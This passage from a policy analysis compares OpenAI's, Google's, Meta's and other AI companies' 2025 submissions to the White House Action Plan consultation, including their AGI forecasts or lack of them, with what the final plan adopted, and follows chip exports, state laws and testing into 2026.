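Anthropic had asked for tighter limits on the middle tier, while OpenAI wanted to move many countries out of that tier. The two companies were closer on China. OpenAI suggested extending controls to advanced chips used for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic wanted to control the H20 because of those same uses. OpenAI also wanted the government to coordinate global bans on Huawei chips and other AI infrastructure aligned with the CCP.

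### Copyright, infrastructure and government use

OpenAI asked the government to protect fair use, the American copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It argued that its models learn patterns from works rather than replicating them, and that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lose fair use access.

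In its 2025 submission, OpenAI asked officials to resist restrictive copyright rules abroad, assess how much data American companies can get, open up more government data, and intervene in domestic debates and lawsuits where necessary. It did not ask for a new copyright statute, although it complained earlier in the filing that no American statute clearly protects AI training.

Its infrastructure proposals ranged from power lines to college savings accounts:

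- public investment, including a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power;
- a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines;
- AI Economic Zones with faster permits and possible exemptions from environmental review;
- use of the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers;
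- a compact with allies to share access to capital and supply chains;
- training for electricians, construction workers and other staff, partly through wider use of tax-advantaged "529" savings plans.

OpenAI noted that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. Unless the permitting reforms sped up the process, a line begun in 2025 might not open until 2035, five years after the 2030 date OpenAI gave for China. Anthropic had proposed 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, but OpenAI set no capacity target.

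OpenAI wanted the government to speed up its security approval, testing and purchasing of AI. It estimated that approval under FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking cloud services, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Temporary waivers could give agencies access to new services about a year earlier. OpenAI suggested that one criterion for faster approval could be whether a company's own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised evaluation, which would favour developers such as OpenAI. It also asked for quicker security clearances for frontier developers and funding for models trained on classified data.

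### AGI or China as the reason

OpenAI did not mention AGI in any of the ten pages of detailed recommendations. It justified them mainly by rivalry with China and sometimes by the general pace of AI:

| Recommendation | Main argument about China | Argument about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Federal partnership and preemption | State laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | Frontier models can increase risks such as cyberattacks |
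| Export controls | Other countries should build on American systems | Little beyond protecting the existing American lead |
| Fair use | Chinese developers will use copyrighted data anyway | More data leads to more powerful innovations |
| Infrastructure | Investment will otherwise go to projects backed by the CCP | Little direct use of the scaling principles |
| Government adoption | China has ambitious targets for its own public sector | Agencies need to keep up with rapid development |

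Most of the recommendations would make about as much sense if AGI were thirty years away. Those on government adoption are the most closely tied to fast progress, since an agency that waits 18 months for approval may get a model that is already out of date, but progress could be that fast without AGI being near.

The workforce proposals are hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close. OpenAI proposed training people for jobs in the AI supply chain, but nothing for workers whom AGI might replace. The filing also omits the warning Altman had given in *Three Observations* that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might require early intervention.

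### DeepSeek and OpenAI's older aims

The Platformer newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of the Chinese company. The columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that the United States would immediately lose to China if its companies had to license data.

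The dates largely support the charge about older aims. OpenAI (2025) published its Economic Blueprint a week before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Axios in *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025), OpenAI already wanted federal rules to preempt state ones and freer exports of frontier models to allies. Data Center Dynamics reported that the earlier infrastructure blueprint included the AI Economic Zones and the National Transmission Highway Act.

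OpenAI wrote in the filing that its proposals came from the Economic Blueprint or, in the case of copyright, updated it. The Fox Business article *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* identified the expanded role for the AI Safety Institute as one of the new ideas.

OpenAI had been warning about China before R1 came out, so DeepSeek gave it a new example for an existing argument. R1 supported part of OpenAI's case, because it was good evidence that a Chinese developer could come close to American models, but it was not evidence that state laws or copyright claims had slowed American developers down.

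The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also disputed OpenAI's factual claims. It denied that DeepSeek was state-subsidised, and accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's China-based app with its freely available model. This matters for privacy because people who run the model on their own computers need not send any data to China. The group also called it hypocritical to praise free markets while asking the government to shut out a competitor.

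The group somewhat overstated OpenAI's proposed ban. It described a ban on Chinese models throughout Tier I countries, but OpenAI had listed a ban on Chinese equipment and models "that violate user privacy and create security risks" among possible security requirements for data centres in those countries. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek seems to put it in that category, though, so the difference may not have mattered much to DeepSeek.

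OpenAI does not appear to have answered either critic directly. Lehane had given his reasons in interviews before either critic published. He told Axios that copyright was "a national security issue" and that the biggest risk might be missing out on the opportunity of AI. He told Fox Business that data was "a national security resource". Neither published interview includes any comment from him on DeepSeek.

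## The 2025 submissions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google replied to the Action Plan RFI on 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI, but wrote far less about AGI. Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, on page ten, in a passage about technical standards. Google wrote there that rapid advances in frontier AI, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", showed the need for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security.

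Google did not define AGI or name a year. Its wording is even less committal than OpenAI's "approaches" and barely counts as an undated claim. Google's web summary of the filing mentioned the potential risks of frontier systems but left out the reference to AGI.

The filing's only forecast for a specific year is about electricity. Google cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024. Google also wrote that the computing power required for training had historically doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year. It did not say how long that would continue or what the resulting models would be able to do.

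### Home-government testing

The mention of AGI introduces a group of recommendations on testing the most capable models. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to:

- create voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks;
- write guidelines for security and for "responsible scaling", the practice of adding safeguards as models become more capable;
- research safety benchmarks and protections such as tamper-proofing;
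- help a private industry of AI evaluators to develop.

Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a company would deal mainly with its own government. Put together, its proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The US government identifies AI capabilities that could threaten national security, and agrees standards and safeguards with industry.
2. Officials build tests in areas where they have unusual expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
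3. A developer whose model has capabilities critical to national security works with its home government on a narrow set of scientifically rigorous tests.
4. Other countries accept those tests under reciprocity agreements, and let the developer sell the model there without further government testing.

Google called its proposal "test once, run everywhere". American officials would test Google's Gemini models, for instance, French officials would test those of the Paris company Mistral, and each country would accept the other's tests. Google wanted to develop the underlying standards with "aligned countries", so it presumably did not expect the US government to accept a Chinese test of DeepSeek.

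The argument for the scheme is good. Few governments know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build one, and those that do can't share everything they know. Repeating the tests in thirty countries would cost a lot and might add little. It would also give more people access to sensitive material, though Google did not make that point.

The proposal's weak point is that a country buying the model would have to trust tests by a government that may be eager for its own company to succeed abroad. Under Google's wording, the developer would only have to "demonstrate collaboration" with its home government, not pass any test. The filing does not specify what would happen if a model did badly, whether foreign officials could see the results, or whether a major update would need a new test.

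Google also had a commercial interest in testing by the US government. In the same part of the filing, it warned that foreign governments might require "duplicative pre-deployment testing" before letting American products in. US testing would remove that barrier whether or not AGI was close, and Google proposed no date for having it in place.

### Google's requests on energy, trade and law

Google tied none of its other recommendations to AGI. It described a possible shortage of new energy as the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines, better-connected regional grids and public help with the financial risk of new kinds of power generation. Unlike Anthropic, it set no target for new capacity.

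Google wanted lighter export rules. It said the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", a group that includes Google, and promised a fuller analysis by 15 May. Anthropic had asked the same administration to tighten the rule. Google also supported quicker export licences and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, including AI tools for catching smugglers.

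Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, listed OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as also supporting preemption. Google argued that a single national framework could focus on national security and avoid a patchwork of rules that would slow development. But the federal evaluations it described were voluntary, so unless Congress made testing mandatory, preemption could have left no American authority able to require tests of frontier models.

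Google's copyright request was close to OpenAI's. The company defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, which let developers train models on publicly available copyrighted work. It argued that this training does not significantly affect copyright owners, and it wanted to avoid what it called unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with them. Each company was limited to one response, but companies could also press the point through a coalition. AI Progress (2025), whose members include Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta and Microsoft, filed separately in support of existing copyright law.

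The most disputed request was Google's proposal that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's development or use should be liable for that step. Developers would document how they trained a model and how people can oversee it, but would not be liable for misuse by customers. Platformer objected that Google would then escape responsibility if someone used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

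Google's reasoning works well for ordinary software. For example, a hospital that uses a general model to sort emergency patients knows things about them that Google doesn't. The reasoning works less well for biological weapons, because Google wanted the government to test models for that danger, and a developer that has seen the results would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. AGI would complicate the rule further, because if a system worked alone for a week, its developer and user might both have had little control over the step that caused the harm.

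The rest of the filing covers a lot of ground:

- more money for basic research, and easier access to computing power, data and advanced models for scientists;
- simpler federal purchasing, with systems from several suppliers that work together;
- regulation by sector, building on existing rules, instead of one set of rules for all AI;
- easier challenges to AI patents granted by mistake;
- retraining for workers, and use of existing immigration powers to recruit AI specialists;
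- opposition to disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections.

### Public forecasts by Google's leaders

On 17 March 2025, four days after the filing, CNBC reported that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, thought AGI would start to emerge over the next five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. According to the New York Times, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff in a February memo that the final race to AGI had begun, but he did not give a year.

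Neither statement is in Google's submission to OSTP, but they show that the company's leaders were thinking about AGI more than the submission's one passing reference, on page ten, suggests.

Even the early end of Hassabis's range falls more than a year after the presidential term ends in January 2029. Going by his estimate, Google could not tell the administration, as Anthropic could, that powerful AI would arrive during its term.

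### Meta's case for open models

The evidence for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral comes from press coverage, not the filings themselves. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* summarised all four filings and reported no AGI forecast from any of them. It gave each company only a few bullet points, so it could easily have left out a brief mention like Google's. But it began its summary of Anthropic's filing with the late 2026 date, so it would probably have included an equally prominent forecast from Meta or Microsoft.

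Meta spent most of its submission arguing for open models, according to Platformer, which got the text from the company. Meta calls its Llama models "open source" because anyone can download them and build on them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term, disagrees because Meta restricts how people may use the models. Many people prefer the term "open weights".

Meta told the White House that US export controls on open models would leave Chinese companies such as DeepSeek free "to set the AI standard on which the world builds", because developers around the world will build on whichever good models they can get. It warned that authoritarian values would then spread through the world's technology. A year earlier, in a reply to another federal consultation, Meta (2024) had given less confrontational reasons for supporting open models, including lower costs for developers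 and help for poorer countries in meeting the UN's development goals.

DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the argument, because developers who lost access to Llama could now download a capable Chinese model. But open release also helps rivals. Platformer pointed out that Meta had not mentioned the researchers caught using Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

The expected date of AGI matters more to this argument than to most of the others. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. That may be an acceptable risk with the chatbots of 2025. But if Meta released a system that met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, it would be giving Nobel-level help to anyone with enough computing power, including the Chinese government. A reader who expects such systems in two years therefore has reason to want limits on open release soon.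 Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on some model weights. IBM sided with Meta and wanted controls to focus on hardware instead, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

PYMNTS reported that Meta asked the government to have federal agencies use open models wherever possible, to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use, and to provide relief from differing state rules.

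### Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers

Microsoft and Amazon both run large cloud businesses, and their recommendations, as PYMNTS reported them, were mostly about power, skills and government customers. Mistral had different concerns:

- Microsoft wanted a modernised grid, permits for data centres, more American manufacturing of grid parts and AI hardware, access to publicly funded data, laws against deepfake fraud, and national training in AI skills.
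- Amazon wanted simpler rules for nuclear power and transmission projects, compatible international standards, practical AI training for workers, and a federal move from old in-house data centres to the cloud.
- Mistral wanted support for open models, antitrust enforcement against dominant companies, restraint in controlling chip exports, and cooperation between countries.

A company could ask for nearly all of this without any view on AGI. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that AI was a general-purpose technology, like electricity and machine tools before it (Smith 2025, in *Winning the AI Race*). Electricity did not arrive on a single date, and on this view governments should care mainly about how quickly people adopt AI.

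In its filing to OSTP, Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, argued against paying attention to AGI (Cohere 2025). It is the only one of these companies known to have done so in its filing. It grouped AGI with "theoretical milestones" that developers measure by "notional benchmarks", and wanted policy to focus on practical uses instead of "the highly speculative hazards of superintelligent machines". It gave no date for AGI and, like OpenAI, mentioned 2030 only as the year by which China aims to overtake the United States.

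As evidence, Cohere said that the leading models' scores on general benchmarks were converging, and that recent breakthroughs had come from better data and training methods rather than computing power. It said its Command A model could run on two chips and do better at business tasks than models running on 32 or more.

This is a reasonable argument against policies that consider only a model's size or computing budget, but a poor one against AGI coming soon. Models can converge while all of them improve quickly, and more efficient methods let developers get further with the same chips. Amodei had treated much the same developments as reasons to expect very capable AI soon.

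Cohere's recommendations suit a smaller company with business customers. It wanted the plan to centre on government adoption, with purchasing rules that give start-ups a fair chance and no blanket licensing of models. It thought AI safety institutes should develop measurements and advise other agencies, but not regulate, and should spend as much effort on present problems such as discrimination and cybersecurity as on speculative risks.

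A search for a submission from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found none, but NITRD's archive is so large that the search may have missed one.

### Possible reasons for giving no date

Cohere said it set AGI aside because its customers need tailored products. The other companies' reasons have to be inferred, and for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon the inference also assumes that the full filings contain no date for AGI.

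Google may have left out an AGI forecast because of its audience. Its submission complained that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and praised the new administration for changing this. A forecast could have drawn attention back to those risks. Platformer thought the companies had heeded Vice President Vance's warning against "hand-wringing about safety", and found the word "safety" once in Google's submission and nowhere in Meta's. But Anthropic gave the same officials a forecast, so writing for this administration did not prevent a company from including one.

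Business models probably matter as well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can sell cloud services to the government whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never, while Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money largely on the promise of much more capable models. This explanation fits Amazon better than Google, which was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI to build those models.

Lawyers may also have preferred that the companies not mention AGI timelines. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had public shareholders in 2025, who can sue over misleading statements, while Anthropic and OpenAI were still private. The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft a further reason to be careful. But any such concerns at Google did not stop Hassabis from giving reporters a forecast that same week.

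Uncertainty is the least convincing explanation for the lack of a timeline in Google's submission. Hassabis expressed his own uncertainty as a five-year range, and Google could have given OSTP the same range with the same hedges.

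## Which recommendations reached America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes none of the companies' forecasts. It does not contain the terms AGI or superintelligence, and it uses "powerful" only in the ordinary sense, as in "the most powerful AI systems". It gives no date for when AI will reach any level of capability, and it sets no deadlines for its actions.

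The plan does use some looser language about the pace of progress. The introduction promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gives no dates. A passage on regulation says AI is at an "early stage". The closest statement to a timeline claim is near the end, where the White House wrote that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. That statement is hedged, undated and limited to particular dangers, so it is consistent with AGI being fifty years away.

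America's AI Action Plan also identified slow adoption by large organisations, more than any shortage of models or tools, as the main obstacle to getting the benefits of AI. It promised that AI would complement workers and not replace them, but also proposed retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. It proposed a research hub at the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", a phrase that could cover both powerful AI by 2027 and modest improvements in office software.

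Commentators disagreed about the omission. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), welcomed it, arguing that AGI is an arbitrary term with no clear definition. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and expressed concern that the country would be unprepared for machines that act against their makers' wishes. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted a critic who considered the plan a missed opportunity to discuss losing control of AI. The objection to the term is reasonable, but the White House could have described what it expected AI to be able to do by 2028 without using it.

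### The drafter's own expectations

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who spent about four months at OSTP in 2025, was the plan's main staff writer. He later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that general superintelligence was probably five to ten years away, "maybe a little bit longer".

In June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball explained why the plan's text differed from his views. He said officials in Washington did not expect such rapid progress when he was writing, so he wrote for them as they were in 2025 and as they might be a little later, when he hoped they would take AGI more seriously and reread the plan. For example, the plan recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing resources in a national emergency. Ball said this referred obliquely to the military taking over the country's data centres in a crisis,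 in language mundane enough that few people noticed.

Ball now thinks he should have been more explicit that the plan was about general-purpose agents. This is his recollection, and it may make the plan seem more far-sighted than it was. Still, it is a reminder that a government or company document can omit a forecast held by the person who wrote it.

### Seventeen recommendations compared with the plan

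The table compares the companies' recommendations with the plan's text, not with what the administration did before or afterwards. "Adopted" means only that the White House proposed substantially the same thing.

| Recommendation | Companies | Text of the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a federal body that tests frontier models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | CAISI leads tests, in partnership with developers, for cyber and weapons risks | Adopted |
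| Give intelligence on foreign AI a higher priority | Anthropic | Agencies collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Adopted |
| Share threat information with developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | A new centre shares AI threat information across critical infrastructure | Partly adopted |
| Strengthen security at AI laboratories | Anthropic | Agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders, but set no standards for private laboratories | Partly adopted |
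| Add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No target for capacity | Absent |
| Speed up permits for data centres and power | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Exemptions from environmental review, faster permits and use of federal land | Adopted |
| Control exports of the H20 chip | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement, but no decision on which AI chips to control | Absent |
| Tighten the Diffusion Rule | Anthropic | No mention of the rule | Absent |
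| Help allies build on American AI | OpenAI | Export packages of chips, models and software | Adopted |
| Preempt state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Possible loss of some federal funding for states with restrictive rules | Partly adopted |
| Protect fair use in AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No mention of copyright | Absent |
| Support open models | Meta, Mistral | A "supportive environment", with release decisions left to developers | Adopted |
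| Expand the federal government's use of AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Frontier models for all staff who could benefit, and a shared purchasing system | Adopted |
| Collect new data on AI and work | Anthropic | Analysis of data that agencies already collect, and a research hub | Partly adopted |
| Have countries accept each other's model tests | Google | No arrangement of this kind | Absent |
| Move developers towards a common disclosure standard | Anthropic | No disclosure standard | Absent |
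| Have safety institutes give present problems such as discrimination as much attention as speculative risks | Cohere | NIST removes references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework | Contradicted |

By this count, the White House adopted six of the seventeen recommendations and part of another four. The plan omits six others and contradicts one. These totals depend heavily on how broadly each request is worded, since "speed up permits" is much easier to satisfy than "add 50 gigawatts by 2027".

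The frontier developers' clearest success was on government testing. Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, whose future was in doubt. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and the White House gave it a large role in the plan. CAISI would test American models, check foreign ones for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and recruit leading researchers.

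Under the plan, developers would take part in evaluations voluntarily. Anthropic had wanted the government to require tests if evidence showed that models posed critical national security risks, but the plan contains no such requirement. Transformer pointed out that a system of evaluations is of limited use if companies don't have to evaluate their models.

The White House also adopted narrower versions of some requests. Anthropic wanted security standards for AI laboratories, and the plan proposed standards for high-security data centres. Ball explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published soon after he left the government, that these standards concern facilities under contract to the military or the intelligence agencies. They would not cover a private data centre where a company trains its next model, though thieves would probably target the model there.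 The threat-sharing centre is meant to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and the plan does not include the classified channels or faster security clearances that developers had requested.

The White House stopped well short of preempting state AI laws. Under the plan, federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds for AI, and could limit funding if the rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties. The White House also promised not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". IAPP's analysts, who compared the plan with the comments, thought the White House had gone as far as it could without legislation.

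The White House proposed broader research on AI systems than Anthropic had asked for. The programme, led by the military research agency DARPA, would cover interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to manipulation. Anthropic's filing had asked only for a study of the security and control of highly agentic models. The plan's justification is that military users can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, but the same work could also help prevent accidents, which Anthropic's filing barely mentioned.

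### Why some requests were left out

Ball told Statecraft that he had looked for steps agencies could take immediately with their existing legal powers and budgets. This ruled out anything that needed an act of Congress, including full preemption, most new tax credits, and any statute on AI and copyright.

The need for legislation does not explain all the omissions. President Trump could have announced a 50-gigawatt target himself, since a target is only a statement of intent. The Commerce Department could have controlled exports of the H20 chip under its existing powers. American officials could also have started talks with other governments about accepting each other's tests.

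The plan left out copyright, probably because it was too contentious. IAPP found that nearly all the individuals who commented were worried about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, while OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted that use legally protected. At the launch, the president argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The companies therefore got his public support, but no action by any federal agency.

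The plan covers how to enforce export controls on AI chips, for instance by exploring ways to verify a chip's location. It leaves out which chips to control because, according to Ball, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes its own rules. It does propose new controls on components of chip-making machines. Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted to deny China chips for inference and reinforcement learning, but the plan is compatible with almost any policy on those chips.

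### Adopted items that came with a timeline claim

Anthropic's filing began with an expected date for powerful AI, and OpenAI's called AGI near. Five of the six adopted recommendations therefore appeared in a filing with a timeline claim, though that is only a weak link between the two. The exception is support for open models, since press accounts of the Meta and Mistral filings mention no forecast.

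Government testing is the only adopted recommendation that companies supported with something close to a timeline claim. In arguing for it, Google mentioned progress toward AGI, and Anthropic cited the advances it expected within two to four years. The companies argued for the other adopted recommendations on grounds such as electricity demand, productivity, the general pace of progress and competition with China. The White House gave a similar reason for testing, but wrote "the near future" instead of two to four years. It also accepted the case for more electricity, but left out Anthropic's power target, the request that depended most on a particular year.

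There is no sign that naming a year helped a recommendation reach the plan. Meta and Mistral, which made no known forecast, got much of what they wanted on open models, while Anthropic made the most explicit forecast and did not get what it wanted on the H20, the Diffusion Rule or disclosure. This is not enough to conclude that dates made recommendations less persuasive, because the sample is small and the 50-gigawatt target looked unrealistic by Anthropic's own later estimates.

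### Chip exports after the submissions

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. Anthropic had asked for a stricter version and OpenAI for a looser one, so neither got the version it requested. The decision suited Google better because it had complained that the rule burdened American cloud companies.

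After leaving the White House, Ball told Statecraft that the rule had offended many countries by dividing the world into groups. He still saw a case for a simpler global licensing system that would keep most computing power in the United States and favour American companies in building the rest. The plan contains no such system. Ball said one could give chipmakers, investors and foreign governments the predictability they lacked.

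The administration restricted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, about a month after Anthropic had asked for controls, but reversed the decision in July, shortly before the plan came out. In May, the restriction might have looked like Anthropic's biggest success.

On the day the plan came out, Anthropic argued for restoring the controls, quoting the plan's words about denying adversaries advanced computing power. It conceded that some of Huawei's chips had more raw computing power than the H20, but said Huawei was struggling to make enough of them. It also argued that selling American chips would not persuade the Chinese government to stop trying to become self-sufficient.

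Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite view. In Ball's summary for Statecraft, Huang's argument was that China should depend on American chips, because if it develops its own industry it may flood the world market with cheaper products. Ball found this reasonable but thought it needed more detail. The government could, for example, choose a chip that was a certain percentage better than China's best and allow a fixed number of sales. Nvidia was then planning another chip, the B30A, with about half the performance of its most advanced products at half the price.

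The administration moved further from Anthropic's position that winter. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. By June 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, the Chinese government had itself restricted purchases of American chips, partly achieving what Anthropic had wanted from Washington. The Cognitive Revolution lists the decision among the events that surprised Ball, who had apparently expected China to take the chips. The restrictions also weaken Huang's argument, since a government that turns down American chips is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on them.

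### State laws, model exports and testing since the plan

The preemption of state AI laws that OpenAI and Google wanted had already failed in Congress before the plan came out. Republicans had tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. The plan's funding conditions were a much weaker substitute.

The president tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the states kept legislating. In June 2026, The Cognitive Revolution said the states were acting in the absence of preemption, and pointed to similar transparency provisions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

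Anthropic had asked the White House to encourage AI developers to disclose more, but the plan did not include this. States then wrote their own disclosure rules, which they could do because OpenAI and Google had not obtained federal preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic had said in July 2025 that it would prefer one national standard but opposed blocking states from acting if the federal government did not.

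The administration has also departed from the parts of the plan that OpenAI liked. The White House had promised to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an "AI alliance". According to Ball, officials imposed global export controls on frontier models in 2026 with about 90 minutes' notice, and the controls applied to everyone who was not a US person. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this confirmed the fear he had heard most often abroad, especially in Europe, that Americans would turn off the models when they got angry. Anthropic had asked in its 2025 filing for restrictions on exporting "certain model weights", but sudden controls on all non-US persons more than a year later are hard to describe as a response to that request.

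A 2026 executive order on cybersecurity also changed testing by creating a voluntary programme for testing models 30 days before release. Most of its details are classified, and intelligence agencies, in practice probably the National Security Agency, run most of it. CAISI's future had become uncertain by June, less than a year after the plan put it in charge of evaluations. Anthropic had wanted intelligence agencies to work with NIST on testing. Ball objected that the secrecy let officials restrict models the public did not know existed, using standards that outsiders could not examine.

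Ball estimated in the same interview that agencies had completed 30% to 40% of the plan's actions after eleven months. He gave no list, and some of the work is secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. He thought mid-level officials were carrying out the plan fairly well, while cabinet secretaries were reacting to events without consulting it. The plan has no deadlines, which may have hindered the work. Ball had told Statecraft the year before that the provisions of executive orders that officials carry out are the ones with deadlines.

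### Whether the submissions influenced the plan

A match between a company's submission and the plan is weak evidence that the company influenced the plan. Anthropic came close to claiming influence in its July 2025 statement, writing that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its response to OSTP. Later in the statement, it wrote of "alignment" between the two documents, which means only that they are similar.

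Anthropic also overstated some of the overlap between its recommendations and the plan. It credited the plan with assigning the White House budget office to address resource constraints and purchasing obstacles that slow federal adoption of AI. Anthropic had asked for this in March, but the plan's actions on government adoption include no such task. The nearest equivalents are a purchasing toolbox, run by another agency in coordination with the budget office, and some pilot projects to improve public services. Anthropic also praised updated procurement standards that would remove barriers to AI, but the plan's only update to procurement guidelines adds a condition that developers of large language models keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

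Where the plan does match a company's filing, it is often on a recommendation that many other organisations also made. The Hill reviewed industry recommendations before the comment period ended and found that they largely overlapped. IAPP found that, in their comments, organisations frequently called for better energy infrastructure, training in AI skills and cooperation between government and industry, all of which appear in the plan. OSTP would have received many requests for energy infrastructure even without OpenAI's filing.

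The administration had also decided its position on several subjects before the companies wrote. Axios reported on 13 March that officials had already made beating China a major priority and were undoing Biden-era AI policy. President Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and created a council on energy dominance on 14 February, three weeks before Anthropic filed. Companies knew this, and some presumably chose their recommendations to match, in which case the White House influenced the submissions rather than the other way round.

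Common requests are poor evidence of influence. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan had a 95% chance of including faster permits if Anthropic's filing influenced it and a 90% chance if it did not. Finding faster permits in the plan then multiplies the odds of influence by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If a 50-gigawatt target had a 40% chance with influence and a 1% chance without it, finding that target would have multiplied the odds by 40.

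Requests specific to one company are therefore the best test of influence, and the plan left most of them out. It contains no 50-gigawatt target, reciprocal testing arrangement or revised tiers of countries, and it does not address OpenAI's suggestion of faster security approval for companies with highly ranked models. The proposal to gather more intelligence on foreign AI is the most specific match with Anthropic's requests, but a national security official could easily have had the same idea. Some of the administration's most prominent themes came from elsewhere. The White House made action against "woke AI" a top priority, but IAPP found that only a few organisations had asked for it.

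The absence of specific requests doesn't rule out influence. Support for federal testing from several frontier developers may have made it politically safer for officials to keep CAISI in an administration suspicious of anything called AI safety. The plan's wording would show almost no trace of that effect.

### Research on comments and policy

In their study of AI comments, Tran and colleagues summarise mixed findings from academic research on federal rulemaking. Early research found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. With more data, Susan Webb Yackee and others later found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced groups, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found, at best, weak associations between what people ask for and what the rules contain. In a survey of 115 former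 Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 is relevant to claims of credit. It found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, the agency made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping control of the policy.

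OSTP did not need to build such a record, because nobody can sue it for ignoring a response to an RFI. The plan's thirty footnotes cite laws, executive orders, government publications and a speech by the vice president, but no comments. A company therefore cannot point to even an acknowledgement of its comment as evidence that it influenced the plan, and Love found such acknowledgements to be a poor sign of change.

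According to Tran and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Officials may have reached the same conclusion for their own reasons, or the policy may also benefit the public. To show capture, a critic of the Action Plan would need evidence that the companies changed what officials would otherwise have done, and that the public was worse off as a result.

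Most of this research concerns binding rules, whose drafts people can compare with the final text. OSTP published no draft of the plan, so nobody outside the government can make that comparison.

### What Ball said about the comments

Ball's interviews are the best available evidence, because he wrote most of the plan and had read many of the comments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded in August 2025, he said he had also met hundreds of people, and possibly more than a thousand, to gather ideas and feedback. If a company's policy staff repeated a recommendation from its written submission in one of these meetings, he could have taken the idea from the meeting instead.

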